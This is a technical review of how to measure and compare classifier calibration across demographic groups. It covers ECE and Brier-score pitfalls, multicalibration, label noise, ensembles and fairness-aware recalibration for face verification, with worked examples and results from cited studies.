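They also construct two-class classifiers with an ECE of 0 and a variable-based error of 0.25. The error can be nearly twice as large. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.51, and is always right about the youngest 51% of people and always wrong about the rest. Its confidence ECE is 0, but its error by age is 0.50. A classifier can also have an error by age of 0 and a positive ECE, because overconfidence at some scores can cancel underconfidence at others among people of the same age. An audit by age therefore needs both measures.

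### Why separate figures for each group can mislead

Computing ECE separately for each group prevents one group's errors from cancelling another's, but the results are hard to compare because sampling noise raises ECE more in smaller groups. With fifteen equal-mass bins and scores near 0.9, a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on both groups has an expected ECE of about 0.009 on a group of 10,000 images and about 0.041 on a group of 500. It therefore appears more than four times as badly calibrated on the smaller group, which is often a minority.

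Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, found this effect in a skin lesion classifier. Their Brazilian dataset had about twenty times as many images of light-skinned patients as of dark-skinned ones. Over 25 training runs, discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but several calibration measures, including ECE, were better for light-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when the researchers randomly reduced the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one.

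A smaller sample can also hide a real difference, so they repeated the test on simulated data with a known calibration error. With perfectly calibrated scores, ECE was clearly higher on a tenth of the test set than on the whole. This difference shrank as they made the calibration worse, because the real error then outweighed the noise. Group comparisons are therefore least reliable for recalibrated classifiers.

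The Brier score doesn't have this bias, but it depends on the base rate. One attempt to fix this is a balanced Brier score, which averages the squared errors of positives and negatives separately and gives the two averages equal weight. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) include it in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing groups. But balancing doesn't make calibrated groups comparable either. Suppose a classifier gives everyone their own group's base rate. Groups with base rates of 0.50 and 0.10 then have ordinary Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.09, but their balanced scores are 0.25 and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so the group with the lower base rate looks worse instead of better.

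### Making the groups comparable

Petersen and colleagues argue that a calibration measure for comparing groups should not depend on a group's size, its base rate or how well the classifier discriminates within it. No commonly used single-number measure meets all three conditions exactly, so the practical solution is to combine several methods.

The most informative report gives each group's signed gap in every bin, with an uncertainty interval, or plots one reliability diagram per group on the same axes. In the example with older and younger people, either format shows that the classifier errs in opposite directions for the two groups. The bins should be the same for all groups, so that each comparison is between people with similar scores.

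**Equal-size subsampling.** An analyst can draw 500 of the larger group's 10,000 images at random, compute the ECE, and average the results over many draws. Both calibrated groups then have an expected ECE of 0.041. The drawback is that the larger group's ECE is now as inflated as the smaller group's. Noise can also differ between groups of equal size. If the smaller group's scores are near 0.5 instead of 0.9, its expected ECE is 0.069, because outcomes vary most when the probability is one half. Simulating outcomes from each group's predicted probabilities accounts for both size and scores.

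Petersen and colleagues combine the debiased estimate of the average squared gap with a bin search like the monotone sweep, keeping at least ten cases per bin. In simulations where the true calibration error was known, sample size affected the combination less than it affected either method alone. Because they report the square root of the estimate, they must replace negative values with 0, which leaves a little upward bias in small, well-calibrated groups.

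A fair comparison of calibration between groups separates the Brier score's calibration loss from its refinement loss. The classifier's Brier score is 0.226 for older people and 0.130 for younger people, but its calibration loss is 0.008 in both groups. The whole difference is refinement loss, so closing the gap requires a classifier that recognizes older people's smiles better.

To estimate each group's calibration loss, an analyst should fit a separate recalibration map for that group. Ricci Lara and colleagues measured calibration loss as the drop in Brier score after Platt scaling, but they fitted one map to all patients. For the older and younger people, a single map would change nothing, because the scores are already calibrated for everyone together, so the measured loss would be 0 for both groups. Ricci Lara and colleagues' finding that this measure is insensitive to sample size holds,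 but the measure can miss the errors that differ between groups.

#### Intervals and tests

A bootstrap interval for a group should resample people, not images. Photographs or video frames of the same person tend to produce similar errors, so they provide less information than as many photographs of different people. If the errors on any two frames of a person have a correlation of 0.5, then 160 frames of that person provide about as much information as two independent ones. Resampling individual frames would treat all 160 as independent and make the interval far too narrow.

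Two studies by Petersen and colleagues show how much data a comparison needs. The first predicted reoffending by young people in Catalonia, with a test set of about 930 people and 41 overlapping groups of at least 100. The uncertainty intervals were so wide that the study supported almost no conclusions about fairness. The second predicted depression from national records, with about 160,000 test cases and at least 2,000 in every group. Its predictions were clearly better calibrated for some groups than for others, and the groups with worse calibration tended to be small.

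With many groups, some will look poorly calibrated by chance. Sutariya and Petersen test each group against a comparison group, shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a difference chance produces, and correct for the number of tests. To run fewer tests, they compare women under 25 only with people who are neither women nor under 25. This leaves out older women and younger men, so they can't tell whether age, gender or their combination is responsible for a significant result.

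Taking the largest error over many groups has the same problem, since the smallest groups have the noisiest estimates. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, found that the unadjusted maximum was mostly noise. They measure each group with the Kuiper form of calibration error, D_g, and weight it before taking the maximum:

M = max over g of D_g · σ_all/σ_g, where σ_g = √(Σ p(1−p)) / n_g.

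Here σ_g is the standard deviation the group's total gap would have by chance if the classifier were calibrated, and σ_all is the same quantity for everyone. For the calibrated groups of 10,000 and 500 images, the expected values of D_g are about 0.005 and 0.021 before weighting, and both are about 0.005 after weighting.

The weighting makes false alarms less likely, but it also discounts real errors in small groups. A true error of 0.10 in the group of 500 counts for only 0.022. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, weight groups by their share of the population, which would reduce the same error to 0.005. They reason that no realistic sample could reveal errors in a vanishingly small group. That is a good reason not to test such a group, but the weighted number no longer measures how wrong the scores are for the people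 in it. A report that uses either weighting should also give each group's unweighted error and its interval.

#### Bayesian estimates for small groups

Collecting enough labels for a small group can be unrealistic. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, give an example in which a classifier detects 95% of positives in one group and 90% in another. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group is positive. Estimating the difference between the two detection rates to within one percentage point, with 95% probability, takes at least 96,000 labelled cases.

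Their alternative is to fit a recalibration curve for each group,

recalibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a ln s + b ln(1−s))),

where s is the original score. The values a = b = 1 and c = 0 leave the score unchanged. Each group has its own a, b and c, but the model assumes that the groups' values come from a common distribution. A group with few labels therefore borrows information from the others. The result is a range of plausible curves for each group, from which one can read the calibration gap at any score with a 95% interval.

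Ji and colleagues mainly use the curves to estimate differences in accuracy and error rates, for which they also draw on unlabelled cases. Unlabelled cases help less with calibration, because they show how often each score occurs in a group but not how often predictions with that score are right. Borrowing from other groups also pulls a small group's curve towards theirs. If the small group is different, the estimate will understate the difference until there are enough labels to outweigh the assumption that the groups are similar.

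### An audit that found false differences

Software can create apparent differences in calibration between groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) audited a deepfake detector that estimates the probability that a video frame of a face is fake. A preliminary version of the paper reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance (whether the skin looked shiny), but Biswas then found that they came from how the program had binned tied scores.

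Isotonic regression gave many frames the same score before the program computed ECE with equal-mass bins. The program kept tied frames in the order of the data file, which listed real and fake frames in separate blocks, so many bins contained only real or only fake frames.

In the clearest case, nearly all frames had a score of about 0.838, and 83.0% were fake. The correct ECE is 0.008. If every bin contains only real or only fake frames, the ECE becomes 0.170 × 0.838 + 0.830 × 0.162 = 0.277, close to the 0.268 that the program reported. The error is largest where the detector is worst at telling real frames from fake ones, because isotonic regression then merges the most scores. Any group whose faces are harder to judge would therefore also seem badly calibrated.

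Biswas corrected the program by ordering tied frames at random. The ECE of the worst group, middle-aged people, fell from 0.115 to 0.066. These are the corrected differences between the worst group's ECE and the pooled ECE:

| Attribute | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.019 |
| Age | 0.045 | −0.018 to 0.062 |
| Ethnicity | 0.030 | −0.096 to 0.053 |
| Skin appearance | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.018 |

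All four intervals include 0, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The worst group's ECE is almost always above the pooled ECE, even for a fair classifier, so the difference is rarely negative. The intervals reach below 0 only because Biswas chose a bootstrap interval that subtracts the resampled values from twice the original estimate. A simple percentile interval, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled differences, would have excluded 0 for all four attributes. For gender, it would have run from 0.005 to 0.030. Shuffling the group labels among people would be a better test, because it shows how large the difference is when group membership doesn't matter.

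Direct comparisons between two groups, where the difference can be positive or negative, support Biswas's conclusion more strongly. Men's ECE minus women's was −0.013, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.002, and the intervals for age and skin appearance also included 0. But the test frames showed only 70 people, and Biswas resampled by person. Biswas rightly describes the result as a failure to detect a difference, since a gap of several percentage points between age groups remains possible.

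### Group calibration and equal error rates

Group calibration generally conflicts with another common fairness criterion, that errors should be equally frequent in every group. This conflict became prominent when the news organization ProPublica examined a risk score for criminal defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had received higher average scores than white defendants. The company that produced the scores replied that they were calibrated by race.

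Pleiss and colleagues measure the two kinds of error by average scores. The generalized false-positive rate is the average score of the negative cases, and the generalized false-negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among the positive cases. In a calibrated group, a share p of the cases with score p is positive. The negatives with that score therefore contribute p(1−p) to the first kind of error, and the positives contribute the same amount to the second. Averaged over all scores, p(1−p) is the refinement loss R, so with base rate ȳ,

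generalized false-positive rate = R/(1−ȳ) and generalized false-negative rate = R/ȳ.

The ratio of the two rates depends only on the base rate. If two groups have different base rates, both rates can match across the groups only when R is 0 in each group, which requires perfect predictions.

For example, suppose scores are calibrated in two groups with base rates of 0.50 and 0.20, and R is 0.08 in both. In the first group, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.16. In the second, the false-positive rate is 0.10 and the false-negative rate is 0.40. A given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups, and the error rates differ only because the base rates differ.

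Classifiers can be calibrated and also have one error rate that is equal across groups. But Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if neither group's classifier can be improved, no way of achieving this is better than withholding information about people chosen at random. To raise the second group's false-positive rate to 0.16, the classifier would have to give a random 60% of that group its base rate of 0.20 instead of their own scores, which would raise the group's false-negative rate from 0.40 to 0.64. Few people would call that fair, and Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

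Petersen and colleagues point out that the theorem is often overstated. It concerns average scores, not the labels produced by a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.80 and 0.20 in a group with a base rate of 0.50, and scores of 8/11 and 1/7 in a group with a base rate of 0.40. If it is calibrated in both groups, a threshold of one half gives a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 20% in each. Such equal error rates are a special case, however, and will usually diverge when the threshold changes. Salvador and colleagues overstate the theorem in this way when they say that at most two of group calibration, equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates are achievable in practice, since they define the error rates by a threshold.

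### Why ordinary training may bring group calibration

Group calibration does not always need a special method. Liu and colleagues show that a classifier whose loss is close to the best possible must be close to group calibration on average. For the Brier score, let f* be the true probability given both the input and the group, and let the excess loss be the classifier's expected Brier score minus that of f*. The argument has three steps:

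1. The excess loss equals the average of (f − f*)², so the average of |f − f*| is at most its square root.
2. Among people with the same score and group, the frequency of positives is the average of f*. The average absolute gap within groups is therefore at most the average of |f − f*|.
3. Liu and colleagues compare each group's frequency with everyone's frequency at the same score. Each of these frequencies is, on average, within the square root of the excess loss of the score, so they differ by at most twice that on average.

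The second step also limits ordinary ECE. The average of the groups' true ECEs, weighted by group size, is at most the square root of the excess loss, so if the excess loss is 0.0025, that average is at most 0.05.

In experiments with census data, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training gave fairly good group calibration, even for combinations of attributes, if the groups were large enough. This result depends on having enough training data, a model flexible enough to come near f*, and inputs from which group membership can be inferred wherever it affects the outcome. For instance, removing age from the input can worsen calibration across age groups if age can't be inferred from the remaining features.

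The guarantee also holds only on average over everyone. With an overall excess loss of 0.002, a group that makes up 5% of the population can have an ECE of 0.20 if the classifier is perfect for everyone else. Ordinary training therefore protects small groups least, and their calibration is also the hardest to measure.

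## What has been found about the calibration of face classifiers across groups?

Face classifiers that look well calibrated overall can be poorly calibrated for some groups. In one experiment on hair colour, the recalibration method with the lowest pooled ECE had the highest error in its worst group. On a face verification benchmark, ECE and the Brier score rank two recalibration methods in opposite orders, and the differences are probably not due to chance. Few studies report both measures, and errors in the datasets' labels limit what the studies can establish.

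### The datasets and their labels

Much of the research uses three collections of photographs. CelebA contains 202,599 images of celebrities, with labels for gender, face shape, hair and accessories. FairFace and UTKFace have labels for age, gender and race, and FairFace's creators balanced it across racial categories. A commercial labelling company annotated CelebA, and crowd workers labelled FairFace. An algorithm estimated UTKFace's labels, and a person then checked them.

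The labels describe how people look in a photograph, which may differ from how they would describe themselves. Some, such as CelebA's "chubby" and "big lips", are matters of opinion.

Errors in the labels of the predicted attribute can affect groups differently. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested classifiers that predict hair colour from CelebA images. They don't name the positive class, but it is almost certainly blond, the target in earlier work on the same task. In CelebA, 2.1% of the men and 23.9% of the women have the positive label. Suppose the annotators wrongly labelled 1% of the non-blond people of each sex as blond. Then nearly half of the men labelled blond would not be blond, compared with 3% of the women labelled blond. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated to these labels in both groups and still overstate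 men's chance of being blond by a factor of about two.

### Wrong group labels can hide a calibration gap

Many photographs have no group labels, so researchers often use a classifier to infer them. The most widely used is FairFace, named after the dataset. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, note that it assigns only 88% of the faces in one benchmark to the correct one of four ethnic categories.

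They derive how such mistakes distort a comparison between groups. Let p_a be the true rate of some outcome in group a, and let s_a be the share of people labelled as group g who really belong to group a. The error in the measured rate for group g is

Σ s_a (p_a − p_g), summed over every group a other than g.

The measured rate is therefore a mixture, and for a small group most of the mixture can come from other people. Suppose that, among people with a score of 0.80 for "smiling", 10% belong to a minority. In the minority 70% are smiling, and in the majority 90% are. If the inferred labels are wrong 12% of the time in both directions, then out of every 1,000 people:

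- 88 members of the minority and 108 members of the majority have the minority label;
- the measured rate of smiling for the minority label is (88 × 0.70 + 108 × 0.90)/196 = 0.81.

The true calibration gap for the minority is −0.10, but the measured gap is +0.01. An auditor would conclude that the scores are accurate for the minority, although they are too high.

An analyst who knows the error rates of the group labels can solve for the true rates. In this example, the correction recovers the 70% exactly. On real data, it amplifies sampling noise, and does so more as the labels get closer to guesses.

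Both the formula and the correction assume that, within a true group, mistakes in the group label are unrelated to the outcome. This assumption is doubtful for photographs. A blurred face is harder to assign to a group and probably also harder to judge for a smile, so the smile classifier may do worst on the people whose group labels are wrong.

Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also warn against judging a group classifier by its fairness alone, because one that guessed at random would be about equally accurate for everyone and so get a nearly perfect fairness score. They add a test of consistency, which checks whether different photographs of one person receive the same label. Their measure is 0 if all the labels agree, even if they are all wrong, and 1 if the labels are spread evenly over every category. With four categories, a person whose photographs are split equally between two of them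 scores 0.5. Their own classifiers, which build on networks trained for face recognition, do better than FairFace on accuracy, fairness and consistency.

### Hair colour in CelebA

Hansen and colleagues measured calibration in 18 overlapping groups defined by CelebA's labels, including men, women, young people, people with pale skin and people wearing hats. None is an ethnic group. The smallest group, people with pale skin, makes up 4.3% of the images.

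Pooled ECE alone is a poor measure of calibration within these groups because their base rates differ so much. A constant forecast of the overall base rate, 14.8%, would have a pooled ECE of 0 but would be 13 percentage points too high for men and 9 points too low for women.

Hansen and colleagues trained two kinds of network, a vision transformer that had already learned from other images and a ResNet-50 that started from scratch. They then compared ordinary recalibration with two algorithms for multicalibration. The original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, works as follows:

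1. Divide the scores into ten bins.
2. In every combination of group and bin, compare the mean score with the observed frequency.
3. If the difference in some combination exceeds a chosen tolerance, shift the scores of those cases to reduce it.
4. Repeat until no combination exceeds the tolerance. Repetition is necessary because the groups overlap, so correcting the scores of women can disturb those of young people.

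The second algorithm, from 2023, treats finding and correcting errors as a game between two players. For each algorithm, Hansen and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one with the lowest worst-group error on validation data.

The table gives their ECE with ten equal-width bins. The ± values are standard deviations over three random splits of the training and validation data.

| Method | Transformer, pooled | Transformer, worst group | ResNet-50, pooled | ResNet-50, worst group |
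|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.016 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.028 ± 0.001 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.072 ± 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.006 |
| Platt scaling | 0.009 | 0.047 ± 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.037 ± 0.004 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.005 | 0.057 ± 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.051 ± 0.009 |
| Multicalibration, original | 0.008 | 0.031 ± 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.024 ± 0.004 |
| Multicalibration, game | 0.006 | 0.038 ± 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.032 ± 0.003 |

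For the ResNet-50, isotonic regression has the lowest pooled ECE of the six methods but the largest error in any single group, so choosing by pooled ECE would mean choosing the method with the worst group result. Its largest group error is 0.051, compared with 0.028 for the network as trained, and this difference is much larger than the spread between splits.

A single recalibration map can do this because it gives everyone with the same score the same new score. Suppose 90 women and 10 men have a score of 0.50, and the positive rate is 60% for the women and 50% for the men. The combined rate is 59%, so the map raises every score to 0.59. The women's gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01, but the men, whose scores were right, now have a gap of −0.09.

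However, isotonic regression may not have caused the whole increase. Recalibration needs held-out data, so Hansen and colleagues trained the recalibrated networks on fewer images than those in the first row. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 94.5% with all the training data and about 93.3% after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression should hardly change accuracy, so most of that drop probably comes from the smaller training set, which may also have made the network's calibration worse.

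For the transformer, the original multicalibration algorithm cut the worst-group error by more than half, and accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.6%. For the ResNet-50, the worst-group error fell by only 0.004, no more than the spread. These results fit Hansen and colleagues' broader conclusion, from experiments on tables, text and images, that models with good calibration from the start tend to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, which leaves multicalibration little to correct.

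Chance may account for much of the smallest worst-group errors. For a calibrated classifier with refinement loss R, tested on n cases in B bins, the expected ECE is at most about

0.80 · √(B·R/n).

This follows from the noise floor for a single bin, because the sum of B square roots is largest when all the terms are equal. If a tenth of CelebA were used for testing, about 870 of the test images would show people with pale skin. With ten bins and a refinement loss of 0.05, chance alone could produce an ECE of up to 0.019 on those images. Taking the largest of 18 values raises the expected result further. The errors of 0.024 and 0.028 are therefore hard to distinguish from noise, but those above 0.05 are not. The standard deviations in the table don't include the noise from the choice of test images, because every split used the same ones.

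Binned and smoothed ECE gave almost the same values here, differing by at most 0.003 for all images together and 0.002 for the worst group.

Hansen and colleagues don't report Brier scores for CelebA, so we can't tell from their results whether the two measures would rank the methods differently. Brier scores for each group would also reflect the groups' very different base rates.

### Measuring group calibration with few labels

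Labelling enough images in every group is expensive. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration errors in groups without a complete set of labels. Its experiments include CelebA with 18 groups.

For each group and score bin, they add up the differences between outcomes and scores and divide by the number of cases in the whole dataset. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value. The sum of the outcomes is the number of positives in that group and bin, and an analyst can estimate this number from two samples, one of known positives and one of unlabelled images:

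share of all images that are positive and in the group and bin = base rate × share of known positives that are in the group and bin.

The calibration gap for blond hair, which has a base rate of 14.8%, can be calculated without labelling any images as "not blond". Suppose that 1% of the images known to show blond people are of men with scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Then 0.148 × 0.01 = 0.148% of all images show blond men in that bin. If 0.2% of the unlabelled images are of men in that bin, with a mean score of 0.85, the observed frequency is 0.148/0.2 = 0.74 and the calibration gap is 0.74 − 0.85 = −0.11.

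The estimate depends heavily on knowing the base rate. If the analyst believed it was 17%, the same calculation would give a frequency of 0.85 and no gap. The known positives must also be a random sample of all positives, and the analyst still needs to know who belongs to each group.

Futami and Ishida also cover a case with no labelled images. Two unlabelled collections are enough if they contain different shares of positives and the analyst knows both shares.

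Checking many groups at once adds little error to the estimate. The error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of group-bin combinations, so going from 18 groups to 1,800 would raise it by only about a third. One reason is that the measure, like Derhake and colleagues' weighting, gives less weight to errors in small groups. If half of the people with pale skin fell in one bin and their scores were off by 0.10, the multicalibration error for that bin would be only 0.043 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002, compared with at least 0.05 in Hansen and colleagues' worst-group ECE.

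In the experiments, estimates from incomplete labels could track those from complete labels. Classifiers trained on incomplete labels were often less well calibrated than those trained on complete labels. Recalibrating with incomplete labels could improve even classifiers trained on complete labels, so a developer could spend the budget for careful labelling on training and use cheaper labels for recalibration.

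### Ensembles on FairFace and UTKFace

A common way to improve a classifier's probabilities is to train several networks separately and average their outputs. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, studied how the gains from averaging ten networks differ between groups. They trained the networks on FairFace and tested them on separate FairFace images and on all of UTKFace. Each network predicted either a person's gender, whether they were at least 40, or whether they were white.

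The ensembles were more accurate than their average member in every comparison, and Schweighofer and colleagues report that they were also better calibrated. But some differences between groups grew. The table shows how results for the ResNet-50 networks changed from the average member to the ensemble. The third column gives the change in the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and the last column gives the change in the difference between their true-positive rates, the shares of actual positives that the classifier detects.

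| Test images and prediction | Accuracy | Difference in positive rates | Difference in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age, by gender | +0.022 | +0.022 | +0.017 |
| FairFace, age, by race | +0.022 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| FairFace, gender, by age | +0.014 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| UTKFace, age, by gender | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.015 |
| UTKFace, race, by age | +0.021 | +0.013 | +0.007 |
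| UTKFace, gender, by age | +0.009 | +0.001 | −0.006 |

The clearest case is age prediction on FairFace, where accuracy rose by 0.022 and the difference between men's and women's positive rates rose by the same amount, with a spread of only 0.003 over five runs. Four of the six combinations of attribute and group on FairFace changed significantly in at least one fairness measure. In most of these, the single networks already treated the groups unequally.

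A larger difference in positive rates isn't necessarily a fault, because it can result from better accuracy. If a larger share of the men than of the women in the test set are over 40, a perfect classifier would reproduce that difference. The same explanation doesn't work for true-positive rates, because a perfect classifier detects every positive in both groups, which makes the difference 0. The increase of 0.017 in the true-positive rate difference means the ensemble improved detection more for one gender than for the other.

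Schweighofer and colleagues trace the uneven gains to how much the ten networks disagree about each group's images. For the Brier score, the connection is exact, because the squared error of the average probability on any image equals the networks' average squared error minus the variance of their probabilities. If two networks give a positive case probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90, their squared errors average 0.085 and the variance is 0.0225. The average probability is 0.75, and its squared error is 0.0625. Averaging therefore can't make the Brier score in any group worse than the networks' average score, and it helps most in the groups where the networks disagree most.

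Averaging the probabilities from several networks can worsen ECE even when it improves the Brier score. Suppose half of the cases are positive and two calibrated networks each give probabilities of 0.25 or 0.75, with mistakes that are independent among the positives and among the negatives. When both networks give 0.75, their average is also 0.75, but 90% of the cases are positive, because two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one. The ensemble's ECE is 0.094, compared with 0 for each network, while its Brier score improves from 0.188 to 0.164. Averaging moves probabilities towards the middle, so it tends to improve calibration when the networks are overconfident and can worsen it when they are already calibrated.

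Schweighofer and colleagues report better calibration for all the test images together, but pooled ECE does not show whether a classifier is calibrated for each group. Their groups are also broad. They divided race into white and non-white, so any overconfidence about one non-white ethnic group could offset underconfidence about another.

A method by Hardt and others sets a separate decision threshold for each group to reduce the differences in outcomes. It worked well and kept most of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. The drawback is that, if the scores are calibrated in both groups, two people with the same probability of being over 40 can receive different labels.

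### Face verification is a different task

In face verification, "positive" means that two images match, and each group consists of pairs of images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is not a probability, so every such system needs a recalibration step before its calibration can be assessed.

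The base rate is also artificial, because half of the pairs in two common benchmarks match. A score of 0.90 that is calibrated on such a benchmark would mean a match probability of about 8% in actual use if only 1% of the pairs there match. Researchers can use results on these benchmarks to compare methods and groups, but the probabilities don't carry over to another setting.

Salvador and colleagues found that using one recalibration map for everyone leaves large errors within groups for face classifiers too. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) shows that for FaceNet, an older network, a single map overstated the probability of a match for Asian pairs and understated it for Caucasian pairs. With one threshold for everyone, the overstatement leads to more false matches among Asian people. The probabilities were also inaccurate for Caucasian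 pairs, even though systems usually serve that group best.

Salvador and colleagues' method, FairCal, sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar faces and recalibrates within each cluster, so it needs no group labels. Brown and Russell replace the clusters with a correction that changes gradually. Their calibrator receives the cosine similarity and the midpoint between the two embeddings, which indicates what kind of face the pair shows. They test three versions:

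- AC-Linear is a logistic regression on the similarity and the midpoint.
- AC-Density starts from Platt scaling and adds a linear correction. The correction also uses the average distance to the 20 nearest midpoints in the training data, which is large for unusual faces.
- AC-MLP is a small neural network.

A calibrator that outputs the true probability given its inputs is calibrated in every group that those inputs identify. Brown and Russell acknowledge that this is not guaranteed for a calibrator fitted to limited data.

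#### Where ECE and the Brier score disagree

Brown and Russell report both measures, which makes their study the best available test of whether the choice matters for faces. On RFW, a benchmark of 24,000 pairs in four ethnic groups, the two measures rank FairCal and AC-Density in opposite orders for all five networks. These are the means and standard deviations over ten parts of the data, with 15 equal-width bins for ECE:

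| Network | ECE, FairCal | ECE, AC-Density | Brier score, FairCal | Brier score, AC-Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace R100 | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.0526 ± 0.0018 | 0.0478 ± 0.0015 |
| AdaFace | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.034 ± 0.003 | 0.0414 ± 0.0029 | 0.0388 ± 0.0020 |
| MagFace | 0.019 ± 0.004 | 0.042 ± 0.005 | 0.0737 ± 0.0036 | 0.0638 ± 0.0030 |
| ArcFace R50 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.026 ± 0.002 | 0.0170 ± 0.0020 | 0.0165 ± 0.0015 |
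| FaceNet | 0.023 ± 0.005 | 0.053 ± 0.007 | 0.1236 ± 0.0038 | 0.1126 ± 0.0034 |

FairCal's advantage in ECE is several times the spread for every network. AC-Density's advantage in the Brier score exceeds the spread for ArcFace R100, MagFace and FaceNet. For AdaFace it is slightly smaller than the spread, but that reversal is probably real too, because the mean of ten parts varies less than a single part. For ArcFace R50, the difference of 0.0005 is too small to be meaningful.

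Better discrimination is the likely cause. AC-Density can assign different probabilities to pairs with the same similarity, depending on the kind of face, so it can change the order of the pairs. Its AUROC was higher than FairCal's for every network, for example 0.974 against 0.961 for MagFace.

Uneven calibration gaps are a much less plausible explanation. For MagFace, AC-Density's ECE of 0.042 implies a calibration loss of at least 0.0018. If the two methods had the same refinement loss, FairCal's calibration loss would have to be 0.0099 higher than AC-Density's, or at least 0.0117. Because FairCal's ECE is only 0.0194, some of its gaps would then have to be at least 0.0117/0.0194 ≈ 0.60, which would be extraordinary for a recalibrated system.

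AC-Density's higher ECE reflects real miscalibration. With 2,400 pairs in each part of the data, a calibrated system with MagFace's refinement loss could have an ECE of up to about 0.017 by chance. This would account for most of FairCal's 0.019 but less than half of AC-Density's 0.042. The error may arise because AC-Density adds a correction to a probability and cuts off the result at 0 and 1, which doesn't ensure that the final number matches the observed frequency. Recalibrating its output on held-out pairs could remove much of the error and further improve AC-Density's Brier score.

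The reversal does not hold on BFW, a larger benchmark with hundreds of thousands of pairs and labels for both ethnicity and gender. AC-Density was worse than FairCal on both measures for all five networks. Some other pairs of methods ranked differently on the two measures, but the differences were small. For ArcFace R50, a method called FRAPPÉ had a slightly better ECE than AC-Linear (0.010 against 0.011) and a slightly worse Brier score (0.0309 against 0.0300), a difference of less than half the spread.

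With ArcFace R100 on LFW, which has only 6,000 pairs, FRAPPÉ had a slightly lower ECE than FairCal (0.032 against 0.034) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.067 against 0.054). The difference in ECE is a third of the spread, so the reversal is due more to noise in ECE than to either method.

#### What the group results measure

To evaluate individual groups, Brown and Russell mainly report the worst group's AUROC and Brier score. Among methods that need no group labels, one version of their method had the lowest worst-group Brier score in seven of nine combinations of benchmark and network. They describe this as a result about the least well-calibrated group, but the group with the highest Brier score may instead be the one whose faces the network is worst at telling apart.

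In their own comparison, most of AC-Density's advantage for the worst group probably comes from better recognition rather than better group calibration. For MagFace on RFW, the worst-group Brier score was 0.079 with AC-Density, 0.090 with FairCal and 0.093 with a reference method that uses the true ethnic labels to fit a separate recalibration map for each group. Separate maps should remove most of each group's calibration error, but they can't change the order of the pairs within a group. The worst group's AUROC, which depends only on that order, was 0.959 with AC-Density and 0.941 with the separate maps.

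Reliability diagrams for FaceNet on RFW give more direct evidence. The new method's points lie closer to the diagonal for the four ethnic groups than those of a single map. Testing whether this holds more widely would require signed calibration gaps with intervals for every network.

The flexible methods can also harm a group that is rare in the recalibration data. Brown and Russell removed most of the African pairs from the data used for fitting and left the test pairs unchanged. The results for African pairs with an ArcFace network were:

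| Method | AUROC, all pairs kept | AUROC, 5% kept | Brier score, all pairs kept | Brier score, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AC-Linear | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| AC-Density | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.075 | 0.088 |

With 5% of the African pairs, both new methods still ranked pairs better than Platt scaling but had worse Brier scores, probably because their probabilities were less well calibrated. Platt scaling's results barely changed, because it fits only two numbers and the other groups supply enough data for both. A developer with few examples from some group might do better with the simpler method, or should at least check that group's calibration before using a more flexible one.

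Repeated photographs may also make the new methods look better than they are. The ten parts of RFW contain different pairs, but the same image can appear in several parts. When Brown and Russell put all pairs that shared an image in the same part, AC-Density's worst-group Brier score with the ArcFace network rose from 0.075 to 0.081, while Platt scaling's stayed at 0.075. AC-Linear still did better than Platt scaling, at 0.066.

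Another weakness of the group results on LFW is that the group labels come from FairFace. If FairFace is wrong about as often on LFW as on the benchmark where it reached 88% accuracy, each small group includes many pairs from larger groups, and the measured differences between groups may be well below the true ones. In another test, Brown and Russell left out people whose predicted attributes were uncertain. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but may remove the faces that are hardest to classify, for which calibration could be worst.
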